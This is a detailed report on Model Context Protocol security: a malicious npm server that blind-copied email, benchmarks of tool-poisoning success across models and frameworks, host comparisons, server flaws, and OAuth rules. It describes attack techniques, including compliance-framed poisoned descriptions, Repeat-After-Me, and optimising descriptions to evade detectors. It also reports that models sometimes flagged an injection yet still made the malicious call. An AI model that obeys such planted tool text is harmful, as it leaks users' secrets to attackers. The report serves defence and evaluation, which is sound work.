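Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, maintains an official server on GitHub but says it had not published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Another developer published a package there under the official server's name, `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi found that the developer had copied Postmark's code and released 15 versions that worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public warning in a database that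 companies can check their software against, appeared nine days later.

Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Its estimate of about 300 affected organisations is a guess that assumes a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads. That is little more than one week's downloads at Koi's rate, so Koi is probably wrong to imply that the package had been in wide use for months. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies already installed would have kept forwarding email.

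The theft happened in the tool's code, which added the hidden recipient to each email the agent sent at the user's request. The model receives a tool's definition and its results but not the code that runs in between, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked the same emails.

Malicious code can also act before the agent does anything. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises a November report by the security company Apiiro on fake servers that offered to check a user's points on two cryptocurrency exchanges. The servers installed malware as soon as the host started them, so a prompt to approve tool calls would not have prevented the infection.

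### A test of 9,720 combinations

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), of the software company Dynatrace, measured how often attacks using misleading text from a server succeed when the agent's tool calls are actually run. They wanted to know whether an agent's resistance comes from the model or from the agent framework, a software library such as LangChain that links a model to tools and runs the loop of model and tool calls. They tested 11 frameworks and, for comparison, direct use of OpenAI's API, which they count as the twelfth. In July 2026 they ran 9,720 tests, combining these 12 with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios.

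In each test, the agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server with poisoned data, and a folder containing a planted secret. The agent then received a harmless task. The researchers set up a receiver at the attacker's address to log incoming requests. They counted an attack as successful if the receiver logged a request or if the agent took a telltale action, such as sending a tool call that contained the attacker's address or the secret. Of the 9,215 tests that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) were successful attacks. Another 505 tests ended in errors or could not run.

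The evidence for the successes has three grades. In 255 of them (12.1%), the secret reached the receiver. In 487 (23.0%), the receiver logged a request that did not contain the secret. In the remaining 1,371 (64.9%), the agent made a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the receiver.

Most calls in that last group could not have produced a receipt. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the receiver. In another 290, the agent only read a planted file, and in 14 it used a tool that the scenario had placed off limits. A real attacker running the malicious server would already have whatever the 1,067 calls contained. But a call could count as a success if it contained only the attacker's address, so these cases do not prove that the secret leaked. Verified thefts make up 2.8% of all tests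 with a verdict, which is a minimum for actual theft. The 22.9% figure measures how often agents started to follow the attacker's instructions.

The choice of model made the largest difference. The table shows nine of the 18.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tests with a verdict | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
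| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, but Mistral's newer model did worse than its predecessor, so a company cannot assume that an upgrade will help. It also cannot rely on a model's warnings, because in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's output identified the text as a prompt injection, but the model still went on to make the malicious call.

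The wording of the attack also mattered. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded in 66.0% of tests, while instructions in invisible characters never succeeded. Attacks on the inputs of a call, which the study calls parameter binding, succeeded in 51.9% of 208 tests. A single scenario produces about that many tests, so the figure may not apply to such attacks in general.

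### Why most frameworks scored alike

Nine of the 12 configurations, including direct use of OpenAI's API, had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found that no framework checked a tool's description before passing it to the model, so the same model received much the same text from each framework. When they reported problems of this kind to vendors, the vendors rejected the reports. For a typical model, the best and worst of the nine configurations were about 10 percentage points apart, and for Llama 4 Maverick the gap was 36.5 points. A company that has already chosen a model may therefore still find one framework safer than another.

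Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool, so the framework stopped with an error before the model received anything. The researchers counted these 250 tests as resisted attacks. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate is 25.0%, about the same as the others. The rule is useful against name copying, but it would also block two legitimate servers that each have a tool called `search`.

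AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its tool-running component rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required. The model still wrote those calls, so a different set-up of the same framework might carry them out. The study did not measure how often agents completed their tasks without an attack, so AG2 may also be failing at legitimate calls. Smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code, and the researchers suspect that safety training on ordinary tool definitions does not carry over to that format.

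Some of the similarity may come from the test itself. For five frameworks, including LangChain, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious tool whenever two tools had the same name. Otherwise, the frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the tools. In normal use, some of these frameworks might have the same accidental protection as Pydantic AI.

A second full run gave almost the same overall rate, and 93.5% of the individual verdicts were identical. But each test consisted of a single user request, and the study measured only data theft, not other harm such as a false payment. The attacks were also fixed and based on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, so a low rate has the same limitation as in the contest tests in Anthropic's system card.

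### Why earlier tests reported higher figures

Earlier studies reported success rates of 70% or 80%, partly because they measured success differently. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 model configurations on 1,348 cases written for 45 real servers. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The researchers put the poisoned definition into the system prompt and counted a success if the model wrote a tool call that matched the attacker's aim, without checking what would happen when software ran it. The 72.8% is also the figure for the most vulnerable model, so it should be compared with the highest rate in the newer study, 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, rather than with the overall 22.9%.

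MCPTox still helps explain which descriptions work. An effective one states when to act, what to do and why it is supposedly necessary. When Wang and colleagues took attack texts designed for tool results and put them in descriptions, the success rate fell to almost zero, probably because those texts did not state when the model should act. The most successful attacks changed one input in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They worked 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for background rules that led the model to call an unrelated tool. The false rule in the WhatsApp demonstration also changed the inputs of a call the user wanted.

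Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of poisoned descriptions in *MCP-ITP*. Their program revised each description over several rounds, using one model to check whether the attack worked and another to check whether it looked malicious. Success again meant that the model chose the tool the attacker wanted. The success rate reached 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model, compared with 48.2% for the handwritten descriptions from MCPTox.

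These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The same 548 handwritten cases succeeded 48.2% of the time in Li and colleagues' test, but at most 6.8% of the time against GPT-3.5-turbo in MCPTox's own test. The gap is even wider for DeepSeek-R1, where attacks succeeded 70.9% of the time on average in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. In the newer study, an attack needed a tool call that actually ran, so the model may have resisted the attacks or may seldom have managed to call tools at all. Without a measurement of normal task completion, nobody can tell which. A company comparing models should therefore run the same test on all of them, in its own set-up.

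### How host applications compare

Most office workers use a finished application, whose developer decides what they see and what needs their approval. For *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven of these applications, known as hosts, in November 2025. They tried four attacks using poisoned tools: reading private files, recording the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script.

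| Host | Reading files | Recording activity | Deceptive link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

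"Safe" means the attack failed, "unsafe" that it succeeded, and "partial" that it succeeded in part or with some warning or limit. Cursor failed all four tests. Huang and colleagues rank Claude Desktop and Cline as the safest, but Cline ran the script. According to the detailed results, Cline and Cursor ran it when explicitly told to, so this is a weaker case of deception than the others. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test only because they run in a text terminal, where the attack could not produce a clickable link.

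The study attributes the differences to the applications and argues that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Its design cannot support that conclusion because the applications did not all run the same model. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI and Langflow used other models, Cline used two, and Cursor ran on its default selection of several. In many of the safe cases, the model itself refused the instruction. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly, much like the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The versions are also more than a year old, so the table is a poor guide to buying any of these products now. The table does show that two applications connected to the same malicious server can expose a user to very different risks.

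### What scanning and fingerprinting can catch

Hosts and frameworks that pass descriptions on unchecked could scan them first. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for three signs of an attack: a command followed by a tool name or web address, encoded text, and a length of more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%) from ten public servers. At that rate, a company whose assistant has 40 tools would get about three false alarms, few enough for someone to check by hand.

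The first check caught every scenario that the scanner rejected. It also caused most of the false alarms, because honest authors often recommend one of their other tools in a description. For example, the accounting server's description includes an instruction to find the supplier first. Some of the 25 scenarios that escaped placed their instructions outside the description, such as in a tool's results. Others presented them as company policy, or used another language or invisible characters. An attacker can also test a description against a scanner before publishing it. When Li and colleagues optimised descriptions this way, one detector's success rate fell from 17.2% to 1.0%, and a stricter detector's fell from 77.4% to 31.4%.

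Fingerprinting detects changes to a tool's definition without judging its content. When the company approves a tool, the host computes a hash of the definition, a short code that changes if even one character changes. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the host recomputes the hashes and blocks any tool whose hash has changed until someone has reviewed it. This would have stopped the WhatsApp attack at the second launch, even if the new wording had looked innocent. The hash has to cover the input schema as well as the description, and preferably also the server instructions and skills, since the model reads those too. Both Invariant Labs and Shaikh and Montaruli recommend such a check, but the newer study did not test it.

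Fingerprinting requires someone to review every legitimate update, so the company loses some of the convenience of discovering new tools automatically. Fingerprinting also doesn't catch a description that was malicious when the company approved it, or instructions in a tool's results. It would have missed `postmark-mcp`, where the theft took place in the code. The company can keep a local server on a fixed package version and review new versions before installing them, which would have kept existing `postmark-mcp` users on the harmless version 1.0.15. It can't do this with a remote server, because the vendor can change the code at any time without changing the definition.

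## What ordinary software flaws do these servers have?

The accounting server in the invoice example comes from an honest vendor, but it can contain the same mistakes as any other program. It might paste an input into a database command, open whatever file a request names, or answer anyone who connects. Programmers have known about these mistakes for decades, but here a model writes the inputs after reading supplier emails, so an outsider can influence them without connecting to the server.

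The model and the software around it may not stop malicious inputs before they reach a server. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack called Repeat-After-Me. The attacker writes text in the format that an agent framework recognises as a tool call, then asks the model to repeat it. The model only copies the text, but the framework treats the copy as a real call and runs it with the attacker's inputs. The attack worked on all six frameworks tested. An input schema offers little protection, because it usually requires only that an input be text, and file paths and command fragments are text too.

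### Four common mistakes

Suppose the accounting server creates PDF payment confirmations by pasting the supplier's name into an operating system command. If an attacker supplies a name containing a character that ends one command and starts another, the operating system runs both, and the attacker can do whatever the server's account is allowed to do. This flaw is called command injection. The same mistake in a database command is called SQL injection, which Akamai found in a server for the Apache Doris database.

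A second tool reads scanned invoices from a folder. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so a file name that begins with several pairs of dots can lead out of the invoice folder and into the payroll files. Programmers call this path traversal. The tool returns the file, nothing crashes, and the log records a successful call. The tool may even be described as reading only invoices, although no code enforces this.

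A third tool downloads an invoice from a web address. The server can reach addresses that the public cannot, such as an internal administration page or the service that gives a cloud provider's machines their credentials. If an email contains such an address and the model passes it to the tool, the server fetches the page and returns it to the model's context. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, lets the attacker use the server's access to the internal network. The attacker still needs a way to get the page out of the network, such as the assistant's email tool.

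The last mistake is that some servers require no login. An attacker then doesn't need to deceive an agent, because anyone who finds the server can request a list of its tools, with instructions for using them, and call them directly. Akamai also found missing authentication and openly accessible data in servers for the database Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS database service. The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

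### The same request forgery at five organisations

Large organisations with their own security teams make these mistakes too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed request forgery flaws in their servers by October 2026: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French state's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five flaws.

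According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned the inputs it received but did not properly restrict redirects, so a request could pass the check and then be redirected to an internal address. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix compares the numerical address with lists of allowed and blocked ranges. It also guards against DNS rebinding, a trick in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one during the download.

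JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documentation. One checked the domain against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank seems to have introduced the flaw itself.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams that shared no code would make the same mistake. The five cases support that prediction, but they can't show how common the flaw is because Mohiuddin chose which servers to examine. The evidence is also uneven, since Google published an advisory that credits Mohiuddin, whereas the details about JPMorgan and Weaviate come from Mohiuddin's own account. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved findings.

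### The dispute over servers that start as local processes

A host starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file. For the clerk's spreadsheet server, the file would name a program and its arguments, and MCP's official software kit would run the program with those arguments. In April 2026 the security company OX Security described this design as a critical flaw at the core of the protocol. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kit runs any command it receives. If the command does not start a server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

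This is harmless as long as the company's own staff write the configuration. It becomes dangerous when an outsider can change it, and OX Security found several products where that was possible:

- LangFlow, a tool for building agents, accepted configurations from visitors who had not logged in. The researchers found more than 915 copies of it on the public internet.
- Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote servers in its interface. Its back end also accepted local ones, so the researchers altered a request and ran commands on Letta's production machines.
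- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent edit the configuration file. Hidden instructions from a malicious website led the agent to add a new entry, which ran at once without the user's approval.

MCP Inspector, MCP's own tool for testing servers, had a related flaw a year earlier. It runs a helper program on the developer's computer that starts local servers on request. Before version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, the helper did not check who sent a request. Oligo Security showed that a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could run commands on the computer by sending the helper a request. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, is rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The fixed version requires a secret token and checks which website a request comes from.

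The maintainers fixed the Inspector, but Anthropic declined to change how the kits start local servers. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic's only on-record word was "expected". OX Security says Anthropic also called the design a secure default and said developers are responsible for checking inputs. Anthropic did update its security guidance nine days after OX Security first contacted it in January 2026, advising caution with local servers. The Model Context Protocol's security policy now states that the local connection is not a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach).

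Anthropic's position is reasonable for a single laptop, where someone who can edit the configuration can usually run programs anyway. It is weaker for a website or an editor that takes its configuration from someone else. OX Security asked for a fixed list of permitted commands or a setting that developers must switch on before the kit will run arbitrary ones. The setting would warn developers who had not noticed the risk, though it would not block anything by itself.

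OX Security's tests show that the list would have to specify the exact arguments allowed with each command. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already allowed only certain commands, but the researchers got around this by giving a permitted program an argument that made it run something else. A company whose servers seldom change could easily maintain such a list.

The evidence for the size of the problem is much weaker than the evidence for the flaws themselves. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* does not explain where the figure of 200,000 comes from. VentureBeat reports that the researchers found 7,000 servers at public addresses with the local connection method active, and extrapolated from them to 200,000. But a local server has no network address of its own, so a scan can at best find applications that start local servers. These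 applications are vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the command that starts the server. The 200,000 is therefore a guess based on 7,000 systems that are worth checking but may not be vulnerable. Downloads of the kits do not measure the number of vulnerable systems either.

OX Security ran commands on six live platforms, and it lists critical or high-severity flaws in ten products. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that developers had patched more than ten flaws, but OX Security's list marks only three as patched. Many independent developers exposed the same dangerous feature, and a safer default might have prevented some of these cases. The findings do not show that every installation of MCP is open to attack.

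### What the surveys measured

Ananto and colleagues examined server code more systematically. They started with 13,875 records in a public collection and kept servers whose code was on GitHub, written in Python or JavaScript, and bookmarked by at least ten users. Of these, 1,404 offered tools that the researchers' software could recognise, 482 could be installed, and 273 completed at least one test call.

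Their test program used each tool's description to work out what its inputs should contain, then sent the tool hostile values for 60 seconds, or longer on some servers. The program reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and removed 152 duplicates. That left 253 verified flaws in 118 of the 273 servers (43%).

| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Returning hostile input unchanged in the output | 115 |
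| Reading or writing files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Letting an input create false entries in a log | 58 |
| Request forgery | 7 |
| Leaking data | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

The first and third types make up more than two thirds of the flaws and are usually less serious. Output passed on unchanged is mainly a problem when a web page displays it, and a false log entry misleads an investigator but does not give an attacker access. Path traversal was by far the most common serious flaw.

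The 43% figure is a poor estimate for business software. Most servers that needed a login or a connected database dropped out of the sample, and the accounting server would probably have been among them. A server for Google Workspace stayed in, but the test machine had no Google account. Only one of the server's tools worked, so the tests could not reach flaws in its other tools.

Other researchers have surveyed running servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines on the internet. *Exposed by Design* combined 11 sources, including package registries and server directories. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) used the official registry and Smithery, a company that lists and hosts servers.

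| Survey | Servers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 that answered an MCP handshake | 40.55% required no authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 tested, out of 640 confirmed | 91.8% did not use OAuth; 68 reportable flaws |
| Sohail | 76 reachable, out of 179 tried | 7 (9%) listed their tools without a login |

OAuth is a standard way to give a program limited access to a user's account, but a server can use another kind of login instead, so the 91.8% figure does not mean that nine servers in ten were open to everyone. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 69.55% of servers did not use OAuth, but 29% of all servers required a fixed key or token.

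The share of open servers also depends on where researchers look. Smithery puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts, and 53 of the 56 that Sohail reached there required a login, compared with ten of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Search engines such as Shodan also pick up machines that nobody has listed in a directory, including abandoned experiments.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one server, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

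The flaws reported in *Exposed by Design* are harder to assess, because only 19 of the 68 advisories were public when the study appeared. The evidence that one server would contact a cloud credential service was that it took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests the server tried to reach the service, but it does not prove that an attacker could have obtained credentials.

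Sohail also found that traffic to 65 of the 76 reachable servers (85.5%) went through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. The sum of the squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.736, far above the usual threshold of 0.25 for a highly concentrated market. An outage at Cloudflare could therefore cut agents off from many tools at once.

But much of this concentration on Cloudflare comes from the sample, since Sohail tried 150 servers from Smithery and only 29 from the official registry. All 56 reachable Smithery servers share one domain. If all of them use Cloudflare, only nine of the other 20 reachable servers do. The 29 were supposedly every remote server in the registry, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 from it in October 2026, so the sample is weak evidence about the present.

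These surveys can't estimate how many servers inside companies have flaws, because public scans don't reach those servers. Private servers may be safer if a security team has reviewed them, or less safe if their developers relied on the firewall and left out the login. The server with the customer records suggests that this happens.

### Remedies that work unchanged

A company can find and limit these flaws with methods it already uses for other software, and these methods do not depend on the model recognising an attack.

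Server authors should validate every input as if a stranger had typed it. Before opening a file, the server should work out the full path, following any shortcuts to other folders, then check that it is inside the permitted folder. Before contacting a web address, it should check the numerical address it is about to contact, and check again after each redirect. When running a command, it should pass the supplier's name to the program as a separate argument, so the operating system never interprets the name as part of the command.

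Sandboxing limits the damage when validation fails. The company can give the invoice-reading server access to only one folder, block it from starting other programs, and restrict its outgoing traffic. Ananto and colleagues saw the need for sandboxing in their own tests, when one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started new processes without limit.

Patching takes more care because staying on a reviewed version, which defends against malicious updates, can also keep out security fixes. A company that had stayed on version 1.4.0 of Google's toolbox, for example, would still have the request-forgery flaw. Companies therefore need someone who follows security advisories and can review an urgent fix within days. A fix for one product also does not protect others. LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many models, has fixed its flaw, but a company that exposes the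 same kind of setting in LangFlow is still exposed.

A company needs an inventory of its MCP servers because it can't patch the ones it doesn't know about. VentureBeat recommends searching employees' computers for MCP configuration files and checking which server programs are running. Each entry should record the version, the person responsible, and the systems the server can reach.

A network scan can then find remote servers that are missing from the inventory. Since the protocol change in July 2026, the scan has to try both the old handshake and the new type of request, or it will miss some servers. The scanner also needs test accounts, because 63 of the 76 servers Sohail reached required a login before showing their tools.

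## Whose authority does an agent use, and who can trace what it did?

Even when the accounting server requires a login, the login may not identify who is behind a payment. The clerk asked for the payment, the model wrote the call, and the client sent it. Which of the three the server recognises determines what the assistant may do and whose name an investigator later finds in the log.

### How the assistant logs in

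For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth. An authorisation server, which the accounting vendor may run itself or leave to another company, checks who the user is and issues access tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the login, which for the invoice assistant works like this:

1. The client sends the accounting server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorisation server. It should also list the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named set of rights attached to a token, such as permission to read supplier records.
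2. The client notes the authorisation server's identity and opens its login page in the clerk's browser. The request states which application is asking, which scopes it wants, and which MCP server the token is for.
3. The clerk logs in and consents. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created before the login, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
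5. The client attaches the token to every request. The accounting server checks that the token is valid, that the authorisation server issued it for this particular server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

Some tokens are signed documents that the server can read. The clerk's might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.accounts.example",
  "sub": "clerk-114",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
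  "aud": "https://mcp.accounts.example",
  "scope": "suppliers:read payments:write",
  "exp": 1796655600
}
```

The `iss` field names the authorisation server that issued the token, and `sub` names the person. The `client_id` field identifies the application, and `aud` (audience) identifies the server that may accept the token. The last two fields give the scopes and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The client sends the token in the request's header, outside the arguments that the model writes, so the model never needs to see it.

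If the token lacks the payment scope, the server should answer the payment call with an error that names the missing scope, and the client can then ask the clerk to approve that scope. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without another login.

Many connections work without any of this. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a local server should take its credentials from its environment, such as settings on the clerk's laptop.

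### Three ways to give an agent its rights

The company still has to choose whose rights the token grants. In the simplest arrangement, the assistant gets all of the clerk's rights. The accounting system's existing permissions then apply, but the assistant has far more access than most tasks need. Excessive access also led to the leak in which the GitHub agent copied private data into a public project. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) attributes that leak to blanket access to all of a user's repositories.

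In the second arrangement, the assistant uses one service account for everybody. Suppose this account can open all supplier contracts because the finance director sometimes asks about them. A temporary worker without access to contracts asks the assistant for the terms of one. The accounting server checks only the service account's permissions and returns the contract, although the worker has not attacked anything. The server's log shows the same account for the worker and the director. Only the host could have stopped the request or recorded who made it. A job that runs overnight with no user present may still need such an account.

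The third arrangement gives the assistant its own identity and only the rights a task requires, so the log can record both the clerk and the assistant. This is the safest of the three, but the rights can accumulate. When a call needs a further scope, the client should request it along with all its earlier scopes, so that it keeps the rights it needs for other work. Suppose the clerk looks up a supplier on Monday, and the assistant gets a read-only token. On Tuesday the clerk approves a payment scope. On Wednesday the clerk wants only an address, but the token still permits payments, and an instruction hidden in that day's email could make the assistant send one. The procedure for adding scopes has no step that removes them, so the company would need to discard the token after each payment and start again with a minimal one.

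How narrow an assistant's rights can be also depends on the vendor. If the accounting server's first refusal doesn't list the necessary scopes, the client requests every scope the server publishes. A vendor that publishes all its scopes therefore gives every assistant full access by default. If the vendor offers only one scope, the company can't choose a narrower one.

### When a server becomes a confused deputy

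A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate rights for a person who lacks them. The service account acted as one for the temporary worker, although the worker used no trick. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a version that exploits the login and affects servers that connect users to another company's service. Suppose the accounting server connects to the company's bank, which identifies the server by a single client ID for all users.

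1. The clerk links the bank account in the normal way. The bank asks for consent and stores a cookie in the clerk's browser so that it need not ask again.
2. The attacker registers a client with the accounting server and gives a reply address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the clerk a link that starts a login for this client, and the clerk clicks it.
4. The bank recognises the accounting server's ID and the cookie, skips the consent page, and sends a code to the accounting server.
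5. The accounting server creates its own code and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the bank connection as the clerk.

The clerk had consented to the accounting server's own access, and the bank could not tell that the request was now on behalf of a different client. MCP therefore requires such a server to get consent for each client before it sends a user to the bank. The consent page must show the client's name, the rights it requests and the reply address.

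Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the accounting server from forwarding the clerk's token to the bank. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must use a separate token for any service it calls. If several services accepted the same token, an attacker who broke into one could use the token at the others. Forwarding could also cause the bank's log to attribute the request to the wrong program. Clients must always name the server they want a token for, but an authorisation server may not support binding the token to the named server. The accounting server then has to find another way to verify that the token is meant for it.

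### How the rules changed between 2024 and 2026

MCP launched without authorisation rules and has added some in each revision since. The table draws on the protocol's changelogs and on the history Dhamsania (2026) gives in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*.

| Version | Main change | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No rules | None; developers devised their own logins or left them out |
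| 26 March 2025 | A common framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Clients and servers had no shared way to log users in |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers only check tokens; clients must name the server each token is for | A malicious server could obtain a token that worked elsewhere |
| 25 November 2025 | Client metadata documents; consent to further scopes as needed | Clients registered under unverified details and asked for broad rights at the start |
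| 28 July 2026 | Issuer checks; credentials tied to one issuer; the older form of registration deprecated | A malicious authorisation server could collect codes or credentials meant for another |

The June 2025 change also spared developers a difficult job. MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, because a dedicated authorisation server did both (Parecki, 2025).

The issuer check protects against a mix-up attack, in which one authorisation server obtains a code issued by another. Suppose the clerk connects a malicious currency converter. During the login, the attacker's authorisation server redirects the browser to the accounting vendor's genuine login page, and the clerk approves. The client receives the vendor's code but has the attacker's server on record for this login, so it sends the code there, along with the secret that should protect it. The attacker can then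 obtain a token for the accounting server.

Under the July 2026 rules, the client compares the issuer named in the reply with the one it recorded before the login, and stops if they differ. This check applies only when the reply names an issuer, although Dhamsania describes it as a requirement. The rules recommend, but do not require, that authorisation servers include the name. If an honest server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client continues and the attack still works. The Model Context Protocol project expects a later version to make the name mandatory.

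The rule on credentials closes a similar gap. Clients that have a lasting ID and password from an authorisation server must now store them under that server's name and never present them to another authorisation server. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the accounting server could direct clients to a new authorisation server and collect the credentials they sent.

Client metadata documents let an authorisation server check which application is requesting access. Under the older method, dynamic registration, a client registered itself under any name it chose. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, objected that authorisation servers had to trust these self-reported details and store them in growing databases. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* lists the same problems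 for its own server.

With the newer method, the client's ID is the web address of a file that lists the application's name and permitted reply addresses. The authorisation server fetches the file and rejects any reply address not listed in it, so an impostor can't simply claim the application's name and have the code sent to another website.

This does not fully protect desktop applications, because they receive the reply at a local address on the user's machine. Malware on the clerk's laptop could point to the genuine application's file, listen at such an address and collect the authorisation code, while the consent page showed the clerk the correct name. Carleton and Parecki acknowledged this risk in their proposal. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) also keeps dynamic registration as a fallback for older authorisation servers.

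These rules still leave each employee to decide which servers to connect. An optional extension moves that decision to the company. Carleton (2026) announced the extension's stable version on 18 June 2026 in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the clerk signs in once through the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins. The client then asks the provider for a signed statement that this clerk may use the accounting server. If the company's policy allows it, the client exchanges the statement for an access token from the vendor's authorisation server. The clerk sees no consent page and can't connect a personal account by mistake.

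Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. The launch announcement from Model Context Protocol lists Claude and Visual Studio Code among the applications that support it, along with seven vendors on the server side, including Asana and Figma. The extension is never active by default.

Its documentation says that withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately, but this is true only of new tokens. The login has no step that cancels a token the vendor has already issued, so a dismissed clerk's assistant might keep its access until the token expires. The single audit trail promised in the announcement would show who gained access to which server. Tool calls go directly to the server, however, so the payments themselves would appear only in other logs.

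### Did the 2026 version shift the burden to server operators?

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. Kale's example is the identifiers that replaced sessions, such as the one for the clerk's batch of twelve payments. Because these identifiers are strings in the conversation, an injected instruction could reveal one to an attacker, who, in Kale's account, could use it as a valid credential.

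The specification doesn't support the general claim, because servers had to check requests before July 2026 and still do. Model Context Protocol (2025), the guidance for the November 2025 version, already required servers with authorisation to verify every request and barred them from using sessions for authentication. The newer guidance also bars servers from treating possession of an identifier as authentication. It recommends storing each batch under the user ID from the verified token, so that an attacker with a stolen batch number and a different login would get an error.

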